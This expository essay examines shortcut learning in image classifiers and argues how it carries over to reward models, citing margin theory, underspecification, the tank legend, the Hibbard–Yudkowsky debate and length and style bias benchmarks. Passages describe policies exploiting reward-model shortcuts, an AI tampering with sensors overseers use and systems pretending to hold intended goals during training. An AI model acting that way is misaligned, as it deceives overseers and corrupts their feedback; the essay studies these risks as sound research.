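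In very wide networks with one hidden layer, amplification creates no bias if the network is linear, but with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product α × μ. Here α is the feature's amplification, and μ increases with its predictivity. A cue with 70% predictivity has a μ of 0.52, so it would overtake a 90% cue once its amplification was more than about 2.4 times as large. The proof assumes little variation within each class and approximates the ReLU formula. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result predicts the direction of the bias but not its size.

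The same trade-off occurs without pictures. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on strings of bits. Each feature was the parity of certain hidden positions in a string, meaning whether they contained an odd or even number of 1s, and longer strings made it harder to find. One experiment combined five easy features, each matching the label 60% of the time, with one harder feature that always matched it. Networks trained on 8,000 examples usually struggled to use the harder feature once its string was ten or more bits long.

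Paren also compared transformers, the design behind language models, with plain fully connected networks. The transformers were less sensitive to noise but more sensitive to low availability. That could matter for reward models, which are usually transformers, but the comparison is loose because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, and because parity is an unusually hard function for networks to learn.

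### A shortcut that beats a perfect cue

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a case in which the core feature is both perfect and easy to read. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and a shortcut z, which equals y in 90% of the training examples and −y in the rest. The model receives 300 numbers:

x = [10z, y, noise]

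The second number is the label, y, and the last 298 are random. The researchers trained a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, on 1,000 examples. They reversed the correlation in the test data, so that z matched y only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified fewer than 40% of the test examples correctly, though it got every training example right. Its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so it had not become stuck at a poor fit to the training data.

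The model was about 90% accurate on new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, and about 30% accurate where they conflicted. This implies that the shortcut moved the model's score more than twice as much as the core feature did.

The shortcut has a head start. If all weights begin at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times its input. This average is 1 for the core feature and 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the shortcut. The shortcut's input is also ten times as large, so its contribution to the score initially grows 80 times as fast. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for a neural network, which learns the spurious feature faster early in training if

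β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is here the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With strengths of 10 and 1 and an α of 0.9, the left side is 8 and the right side is 1. This fits the Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass, which used little but the background. A head start doesn't explain why a model would keep the shortcut for thousands of further passes, however.

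Puli and colleagues explain the persistence through margins. The margin of an example is its label times the model's score, y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right. For two labels, the cross-entropy loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

This loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights, and their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution. That solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. An input with a larger scale needs a smaller weight to produce the same margin:

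| Rule | Weight | Squared weight | Margin if z matches y | Margin if z conflicts with y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | −1 |
| Core feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shortcut is a hundred times easier to use than the core feature, but it gets the examples where the two conflict wrong. A model could correct those errors by using the core feature or by using noise to memorise the examples.

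To memorise k exceptions, the model can set its noise weights to γ times the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's own noise vector is in that sum, and the dot product of a vector of d random numbers with itself is about d, so the exception's margin rises by about γd. For any other example, the dot products are random and largely cancel, so its margin shifts up or down by only about γ√(kd). The squared noise weights add up to about γ²kd.

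Raising an exception's margin from −1 to 1 requires a γ of 2/d, so memorising all k exceptions takes noise weights with a squared norm of 4k/d. With 100 noise inputs per exception, that is 0.04, and the other margins shift by about 0.2. Even if the shortcut and noise weights must grow somewhat to offset those shifts, the total squared norm stays well below the 1 that the core feature requires. The smallest-norm solution therefore relies mostly on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. A new exception has different noise, so the memorised part doesn't help and the shortcut usually gives the wrong answer. The 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set follow the same pattern.

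The theorem in the paper states when this happens. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of exceptions, d the number of inputs and B the factor that scales the shortcut, which is 10 in the example. C₁ and C₂ are constants. Suppose that n is large enough and that

- k is less than n/10,
- d is at least C₁ k log(3n), and
- B is greater than C₂ √(d/k).

Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin solution satisfies B·w_z > w_y, so the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature, and accuracy on new exceptions is no better than guessing. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, if there are few enough exceptions.

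The example is a borderline case for these conditions, with about 100 exceptions in 1,000 examples and only three noise inputs for each exception. The total for memorising all the exceptions by the method above would be about 1.3, higher than for the core feature. The margin argument therefore doesn't fully explain this result, and the shortcut's head start probably contributes.

Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased, but this linear model fails badly. The difference is probably that in Hermann and colleagues' data, the two classes overlap, so no linear model can fit every example, and there are no noise inputs for memorising exceptions. The loss then has a single best solution, and amplifying an input only shrinks its weight. Puli and colleagues similarly note that an earlier analysis without noise inputs concluded that standard training learns only the core feature.

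Puli and colleagues also report the failure in neural networks trained on the same artificial data, and in text. Their text dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.1% on CivilComments and 70.8% on Waterbirds. Losses that discourage large margins raised both figures, which supports the explanation.

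### Causes other than margins

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that removing the tendency to maximise margins does not always remove the shortcut, so that tendency cannot be the only cause. They analysed linear networks with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. The kernel splits the output into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. Training for a time t at a learning rate η multiplies the error in each pattern by exp(−ηλt), so a network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

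In their model, the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Larger clusters produce patterns with larger eigenvalues, provided the centres of the clusters are about equally far from zero. These patterns also keep more influence once training has finished. If the centres are at right angles to one another and the network minimises squared error, the size of the weight on cluster k's direction is

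w_k = π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average variance within clusters. With distances and variance all equal to 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the variance falls to 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The imbalance therefore depends on examples differing within each cluster, as real pictures do. Lim and colleagues criticise Hermann and colleagues' proof for assuming that this variation is small.

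Lim and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs to the cross-entropy loss to control the margins. As the penalty grows, the proportions of the weights approach those from squared-error training, which still favours the large clusters. The shortcut can therefore persist even when training no longer maximises margins.

The two results are compatible. In Puli and colleagues' example, one input equals the label exactly, so a model can give every example the same margin by using that input alone. In the clusters, the data vary in every direction, so no linear rule gives exactly equal margins. Real data resemble the clusters in this respect, which suggests that controlling margins will reduce reliance on shortcuts but not eliminate it.

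The evidence from real networks is weaker than the proof. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut matched the kernel's leading patterns more closely than the true labels did, on both Waterbirds and a set of celebrity portraits. But the researchers had chosen those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which would produce some agreement anyway.

The optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update the parameters, also affects which cue a model uses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser, on handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it tends to learn the dominant feature first, which in that case was the digit. Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Neither optimiser avoids shortcuts in general, and the better choice depends on which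 cue is easier to extract.

### How much data it takes to change cues

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule on N examples is

L + N·D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut with a short description is cheaper when N is small. A longer but more accurate core rule becomes cheaper once N exceeds

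(L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

For example, if the core rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example, the change comes at 100,000 examples. The researchers estimate L from how quickly a network learns the rule as it sees more examples, so a short description here roughly means high availability.

The formula was tested on handwritten digits with two added cues. The digit's colour was a simple shortcut, and a watermark was a highly predictive one that took many examples to learn. With more data, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape. In the experiments with watermarks, still more data made them switch from shape to the watermark. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data can therefore end a network's reliance on a simple cue, but it can also lead the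 network to rely on a complicated one.

The test used cues that the researchers could separate cleanly, which may be harder with natural backgrounds. A sixteenfold increase in training data barely changed the background gap on ImageNet-9. Either that range included no point at which the models switch cues, or the backgrounds added information that the models could not get from the objects.

### When the data do not settle the choice

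Several rules can fit the same training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. In their epidemic example, early case counts determine the difference between the infection rate and the recovery rate, but not either rate alone. Many pairs of rates therefore fit the counts equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

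Underspecification can give models different defects even when they differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Ink on a skin lesion is a different problem because the training data reward the spurious feature, so every model trained in the same way should have the same defect.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated pictures it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. The spread was much smaller on some other tests, such as ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. There it was about twice the spread on ordinary test pictures.

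The researchers found similar variation in text models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, and all had nearly the same test performance. They then checked whether each model rated a sentence about someone in a given occupation, such as a nurse, as more similar to a sentence about a woman or to one about a man. Across the models, the correlation between these judgements and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The data made the gender shortcut possible but did not determine how much a model would rely on it.

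A larger model doesn't resolve this ambiguity. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a news dataset in which each publisher's articles are either all real or all fake. A rule that recognises the publisher's style therefore fits the labels as well as one that checks the facts. A pretrained transformer ranked the articles almost perfectly on ordinary test data. When style stopped predicting the label, its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell 2.5 times as much as a simple linear model's.

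Differences between seeds can also arise before a model is trained on its final task. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The models' losses all fell within a 5% band. They then trained each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. In each training question, all four cities were either in the Americas or in the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Copying a good model's internal representation of the cities into two poor ones raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, but copying its outputs did not help.

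Reward models show the same problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Within each task and size, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 points. But when the reward models picked the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, on both summaries and helpful dialogue. Some of these disagreements may have been between responses of nearly equal quality, but the models also gave clearly lower scores to the responses picked by models with other pretraining seeds.

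*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that ten reward models trained on the same preferences give different scores to the same answers. This is weaker evidence of disagreement, because a reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between two answers' scores.

More varied data can reduce the problem. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, includes training data from several sources and a separate shifted validation set for choosing between models. The average standard deviation, excluding two data sets that measure performance on small subgroups, was 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 points without it. The researchers suggest that these figures may be so close because the training data is varied and the validation set is shifted.

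### Which of these causes depend on images

Only the pixel footprint is specific to images:

| Cause | Specific to images? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The spurious feature adds information | No | The best predictor uses any informative cue, whatever the type of data |
| Large pixel footprint | Yes | Text has no pixels, so a counterpart such as length or repetition needs its own test |
| Nonlinear networks overuse available cues | No | Hermann and colleagues found the effect in plain vectors, and Paren found a similar one in bit strings |
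| Cross-entropy loss favours large margins | No | The reward model's loss has the same form, with the score gap r(x, c) − r(x, d) as the margin |
| Large clusters dominate the solution | No | The proof by Lim and colleagues applies to any vectors that form such clusters, though they tested it only on pictures and points in a plane |
| Held-out data do not settle the choice of rule | No | D'Amour and colleagues found this in text models, and Eisenstein and colleagues in reward models |

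The margin theorem also requires a core feature that determines every label, a condition that preference data may not meet. Raters often disagree, as those for InstructGPT did, so no property of the responses could predict all of their choices.

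## The argument from image classifiers to reward models

People worried about shortcuts in learned rewards well before anyone trained a reward model on a chatbot's answers. Much of the early debate concerned a story about army tanks and a thought experiment about smiling faces. The participants disagreed about whether a capable system would still make such mistakes, and the answer affects how far results from image classifiers carry over to reward models.

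### The tank detector that learned the weather

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, retells a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It then labelled the other 100 photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

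Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) looks for its source and finds a 1992 paper by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that calls it a "legend". A book that Hubert Dreyfus published the same year repeats the story almost word for word but doesn't call it a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a later essay by Gwern, collects many more versions, none of which leads back to a report of the experiment. They differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the telltale feature was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed, and whether anyone noticed within hours or only after deployment.

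The story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk he had attended roughly fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks, where he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk may have been about work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964 on finding tanks in aerial photographs. Their method reduced pictures to something like outlines, which removes differences in overall brightness, so it probably could not have made that mistake. The Army then classified the final reports, and no correction was ever published. The link between Fredkin's question and Kanal and Randall's work is a guess, but no other version of the story has better support.

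The same problem occurs in real cases. Gwern quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose group built a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box at a time, so they photographed one class at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels that influenced its answers showed that it used the bubbles and ignored the insects.

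### A learned recogniser of happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to give AI systems good motives. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build these recognisers into more powerful machines as a source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. In today's terms, the recogniser is a reward model and the more powerful machine is the policy.

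Yudkowsky objected in a draft book chapter that the recogniser might treat a tiny picture of a smiley face like a smiling person. A powerful enough machine could then collect reward by filling the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. He noted that even simple networks can learn that distinction. In another reply, quoted by Yudkowsky, he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, so critics should not assume a "poor implementation".

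Hibbard's reply is stronger now than it was in 2006. A current language model can explain why a drawing of a smile is not a happy person, and developers build reward models from such models.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is a different ability from deciding whether they belong to the same category. A system can easily detect that a molecular smiley face differs from a human face, just as it can detect that any two photographs differ, and still count both as smiles. If the positive training examples are all human smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats, boats and cars, a rule that accepts the molecular face and a rule that rejects it both fit every label.

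He supports this by counting the possible rules. There are N = 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. A rule that sorts them into smiles and non-smiles puts each picture in one of two groups, so there are 2^N possible rules. Once n of the pictures are labeled, 2^(N − n) rules fit all the labels, and exactly half of those classify any given new picture as a smile. The choice among them depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules to others.

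The counting argument shows that labels do not determine which rule a network learns. It does not show that the network will learn an unintended rule, since the argument applies equally to learners that generalise well. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks prefer the rules that people have in mind. Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of teaching a program chess by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2017, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by learning from the outcomes of its own games. However, the rules of chess gave it a correct label for every new game, whereas a recogniser of happiness would have neither error-free labels nor an automatic supply of new ones.

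His better argument concerns cases that nobody considered when labelling. He writes that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a system whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. The people who labelled the pictures would never have needed the considerations that decide this question, so the labels don't reflect them.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky could both be right about the smiley face. A capable system may well represent the difference between a drawing and a person, as Hibbard expected, while nothing in the training labels makes its reward depend on that difference.

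Yudkowsky also objected that the proposal could fail even if the recogniser accepted exactly the expressions that people would call smiles. A weak machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could force faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that his original proposal could lead AI systems to alter people so that they express more happiness. His revised design rates each possible future by the values that people hold now, as predicted by a learned model, so changing people would earn no extra reward. The learned model could still contain shortcuts. Experiments on image classifiers provide little evidence about the problem of AI systems altering people for reward, because a classifier cannot change the scene it labels.

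### The dispute over learned faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, challenges the claim that human values are "fragile" by pointing to image generators, which could by then produce convincing photographs of people who do not exist. Yudkowsky had argued that if a machine's values lacked a single component, such as a dislike of boredom, it could create a future that people would find almost worthless. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet generators almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A model trained on many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind, and more data reduces them.

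Grace also asks for a concrete example of a goal that is close enough to human values to result from extensive training but would still be disastrous, and says she could not think of one. She suggests that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it might act on them better than she does. She makes an exception for systems that only pretend to have the intended goal during training.

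Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned estimate, and suppose the two differ by at most ε for every outcome. If s* is the best outcome by the true measure and s′ the best by the learned one, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

Choosing by the learned estimate therefore loses at most 2ε. But this bound holds only if the error is small everywhere, and they expect learned values to be nearly right in ordinary cases and badly wrong in a few others. Their example is an AI system that interferes with the cameras and other sensors people use to check on it. Everything looks fine to the people giving feedback, so a reward model trained on their judgements gives this outcome a high score.

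A reward model can have a small average error and still badly overrate a few responses. Suppose it scores 999 responses in 1,000 correctly and overrates the remaining one so much that it beats all the others. The problem would barely show up in a held-out test. If a system writes 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep an overrated response about 1.6% of the time. If it writes 1,000, it will keep one about 63% of the time.

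The same reasoning explains why Jenner and Treutlein consider faces a poor comparison. A face generator produces typical examples from the range covered by its training data. Getting results better than any in that data would require searching for the output that a learned model scores highest, and the image that a face-recognition network scores highest does not look like a face.

Defenders of Grace's point replied that nobody generates pictures by that kind of search. Image generators stay close to realistic pictures and use a learned judge only to steer among them. The KL penalty plays a similar role in chatbot training, so extreme searches are not the right comparison there either. But the penalty does little to prevent fluent padding. Faces are also unusually easy to check because almost anyone can spot a wrong one, while raters often cannot tell whether a technical answer is correct.

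Grace's evidence shows that networks can learn a complicated concept from examples without losing its main parts, but not whether a learned judge uses all those parts when an easier cue is available. The animal classifiers in the background experiments had also learned a lot about animals, and many still gave different answers when the background changed.

### Four premises

The case for expecting shortcuts in reward models can be set out in four premises:

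1. Image classifiers take shortcuts under known conditions. A spurious feature predicts the label well in the training data, the network can extract it easily, and few examples contradict it.
2. These conditions concern the data, the loss and the learner, and do not require the input to be a picture.
3. The training of reward models meets the conditions.
4. The resulting errors matter, because they change what the policy learns to do.

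The first three premises together imply that reward models will contain shortcuts, and the fourth implies that those shortcuts are a problem for the systems developers train with these models. The argument depends only on the same causes producing shortcuts in both image classifiers and reward models, so pictures and answers can otherwise be quite different.

Gwern disputes the importance of the first premise. Modern image pipelines standardise brightness and train on randomly brightened, cropped and recoloured copies of each picture. Convolutional networks favour edges and shapes. Most are first trained on a thousand or more classes, and no single shortcut works for many of them at once. Bias in a data set can lower accuracy, but it rarely makes a classifier useless. Gwern cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when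 tested on another collection.

These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would learn the weather from 100 photographs, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would learn backgrounds. Brightening a picture of a cow leaves the grass in place, and developers randomise brightness only because they already recognise it as a possible cue. Grass also has edges and texture. The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet still lost some accuracy when the background changed. The premise therefore holds if "taking a shortcut" means relying partly on a spurious feature, but not if it means ignoring the object.

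Critics of the second premise can object that a reward model begins as a language model trained on text about physics, law and medicine, so it may extract the correctness of an answer more easily than an image network extracts a bird's body. The proofs and experiments on plain vectors, bit strings and online comments show that shortcuts can arise without pictures, but which cue is easier in a given set of preference pairs has to be measured separately. The direction of the effect carries over to text, but its size can't be inferred from the results on pictures.

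The third premise is the least secure, because no one built ordinary preference data with known core and spurious features, the way Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds. The responses being compared also share a prompt, which removes many possible cues, and disagreement among raters violates a condition of the margin theorem.

That disagreement could nevertheless make shortcuts more likely by reducing the advantage of the core feature. Suppose raters pick the better response with probability a, and a spurious feature such as length points to the better response in a fraction q of pairs. If the raters' mistakes have nothing to do with length, length matches their choice with probability aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). The core feature's lead in predictivity is then

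a − [aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)] = (1 − q)(2a − 1)

With perfect raters and a q of 80%, the lead is 20 points. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each independently picked the better response with probability a, they would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so a is about 84%. The lead then shrinks to about 13 points, which means an easy cue has a smaller deficit to overcome when labels are noisy. If raters choose at random, the lead disappears.

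The calculation also assumes that the labels are not biased towards length. A shortcut and a label bias can produce the same scores but need different fixes, so evidence for the third premise has to distinguish between them.

Gwern disputes the fourth premise, arguing that errors from biased data tend to be self-limiting, especially in a system that keeps learning, where each mistake in use becomes a counterexample for the next round of training. This fits AlphaZero, where misjudging a position leads to a lost game and then to a corrected estimate. It fits a reward model only if people judge the policy's new responses and notice what is wrong with them. When the reward model is fixed, a response that exploits its shortcut receives a high score, and the training loop does not record a mistake.

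Gwern considers badly chosen reward functions a greater danger than biased data, because a more capable learner pursues a wrong objective more effectively. The two problems are connected when the reward is learned, because bias in the preference data produces a shortcut in the reward model, and the policy is trained to maximize that model's score.

Another reason to doubt the fourth premise is that developers now train much of a model's skill in mathematics and programming on tasks with checkable answers, which need no learned judge. The premise then applies only to qualities that a program cannot check, such as helpfulness and tact, and to the oversight of conduct, but this gives no reason to expect fewer shortcuts in those areas.

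### Six predictions

If the premises are right, experiments on reward models and other learned overseers should resemble those on image classifiers in six ways. Each prediction could turn out to be false.

1. Reward models will have high accuracy on held-out pairs and much lower accuracy on conflict tests. An overall figure can hide the difference. If a model ranks 95% of pairs correctly when length agrees with quality and 40% when the two conflict, and conflicts make up a tenth of the held-out set, its accuracy is 89.5%. Equal accuracy on both kinds of pair, across many spurious features, would refute the prediction. A low score on conflict pairs is not enough to confirm it, because those pairs may be harder for other reasons, as the animals in the CounterAnimal photographs were. A fair comparison keeps the content of each answer the same and changes only the spurious feature.

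2. Reward models will rely on easy cues more than their reliability justifies, and sometimes more than on a harder cue that predicts the label better. To test this, researchers need preference pairs in which they can vary ease and reliability separately, as Hermann and colleagues did with artificial data. They also need a measure of ease that they fix in advance, such as the number of examples a model needs to learn each cue on its own. The prediction fails if reliance follows reliability alone.

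3. Larger models and broader pretraining will reduce reliance on spurious features without ending it. The image results on this were mixed. Gwern mentions a 2019 comparison on a standard set of photographs in which an older type of classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. A neural network used the horse itself, although it may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky. Two opposite results would count against the prediction. If the most capable reward models had no measurable reliance left, Hibbard's view of capable recognisers would look correct. If reliance stayed constant or grew with scale, the hope that broad training erodes cheap tricks would be wrong.

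4. A reward model that scores a pair wrongly will often represent the core feature internally without giving it enough weight, as vision transformers did in their "found-but-lost" errors. The equivalent test trains a probe on the reward model's internal activity to detect correctness, then applies it to pairs that the model ranked wrongly. If the probe does no better than guessing on those pairs, and other methods of reading out the feature fail too, the prediction is wrong for that model. Success needs a control as well, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself. The probe should do clearly better than one trained on the same activity with shuffled labels.

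5. Removing one spurious feature from the data or the score will increase reliance on another. The reason lies in the loss. A pair's push on the parameters is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(m), where m is the score gap in favour of the chosen response. If length alone produces a gap of 3, the push is about 0.05. Without length the gap may be close to 0, and the push rises to 0.5. That pressure strengthens any remaining cue that predicts the choice, whether it is correctness or a confident tone. When a policy makes the corresponding shift after a change to its reward, the result is bias substitution. The prediction would be false if the extra weight regularly went to the core feature and reliance on other spurious features stayed level or fell. Testing it means measuring several features before and after the repair, because a test of the removed feature alone would report success either way.

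6. Reward models that perform equally well on held-out pairs will differ much more from one another on shifted data, even when only their random seeds differ. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained already behaved somewhat like this, so this prediction is partly a description of a known result, and newer models provide a better test of it. An equally small spread between seeds on both kinds of data would refute it. Raw spreads can mislead, however. If models made errors independently, accuracies near 60% would vary more than twice as much as accuracies near 95% on a test of the same size, simply because there is more room for chance. The spread under shift has to exceed that difference before it says anything about the rules that the models learned.

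## Surface features that reward models score

The first three predictions concern a reward model's scores, so researchers can test them without training a policy. The oldest evidence is about length.

### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack uses readers' votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote one deliberately better reply and one deliberately worse one. The models' scores correlated with response length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

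Longer answers may be better, so a correlation between length and reward does not prove a shortcut. The researchers therefore balanced the training pairs so that the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer. On WebGPT the correlation vanished and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, so that model had apparently relied mostly on length to predict people's choices. On Stack accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. The RLCD model's rewards still had a correlation of 0.62 with length after balancing. In the same study, a policy trained on a reward that measured only length did about as well as one trained on a learned reward.

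Length bias was common in reward models in 2024. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's typical score for answers of a given length and subtracted it from the score the model gave. Across 33 reward models, this raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test, by 3.11 points on average. One model gained 9.22 points, and the worst result was a loss of about one point.

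Length is not a very reliable cue. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), people chose the longer answer in 58% of 5,000 test pairs from an Anthropic data set. Singhal and colleagues also found only a slight imbalance towards longer answers in their data. Yet length correlates with the reward model's score at up to 0.72, which fits the second prediction, that reward models rely on easy cues more than the cues' reliability justifies. But none of these studies varied ease and reliability separately, so the support is indirect.

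### Long and short answers to the same problem

Fein and colleagues separated length from correctness by comparing three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. They had a small language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times as long without changing the result, and these longer versions averaged 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would rank the original and longer correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

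None of the five models did. The oldest, which the OpenAssistant project built on a language model called DeBERTa and released in 2023, gained from length, and the four newer ones lost:

| Reward model | Short correct answer beats the wrong one | Long correct answer beats the wrong one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
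| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa was at chance when the answers had similar lengths, so its 83.7% reflects length and hardly any mathematics. The newer models usually scored correct solutions above wrong ones, but padding lowered their accuracy by up to 25 points. Marking down padding is reasonable, since few readers want a solution three times as long as necessary. But ranking a padded correct solution below a wrong one is an error if the score is meant to put correctness first.

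These triplets never pair a long wrong answer with a short right one, so they don't test the more familiar worry that a reward model will prefer the long one. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to test this. It has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most of the benchmark. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model, so a reward model could score well by favouring the stronger model's style.

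Each response in RM-Bench comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. In three easy comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, in three normal ones the styles match, and in three hard ones the wrong response is more elaborate. The same content appears at every level, so the drop in accuracy from easy to hard measures the effect of style, much as ImageNet-9 measured the effect of backgrounds.

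The best reward model in the 2024 comparison, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming, so it scored the more elaborate wrong answer higher about seven times in ten. Of the 20 highest-ranked models, 13 did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons overall. These results strongly support the first prediction, that accuracy is high when style and content agree and much lower when they conflict.

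Later benchmarks test more cues. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses JudgeBiasBench, which includes answers rewritten to sound more authoritative, assertive, flattering or concrete. It also uses 1,000 pairs in which style conflicts with people's preferences.

### Why length helps in one test and hurts in the other

Skywork-Qwen-8B had opposite results on the two tests. On RM-Bench, it scored 91.9% when the right answer was the more elaborate one and 70.1% when it was not. On the mathematics triplets, it did worse when the right answer was longer.

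The two tests probably measure different things. RM-Bench makes its short versions by summarising the long ones, so the long versions often contain more information. Its short correct answers to general-knowledge questions average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its detailed ones average 351. In the triplets, the short answer is already a full solution, and the rewrite mostly repeats it. RM-Bench also changes the formatting, which stays the same in the triplets.

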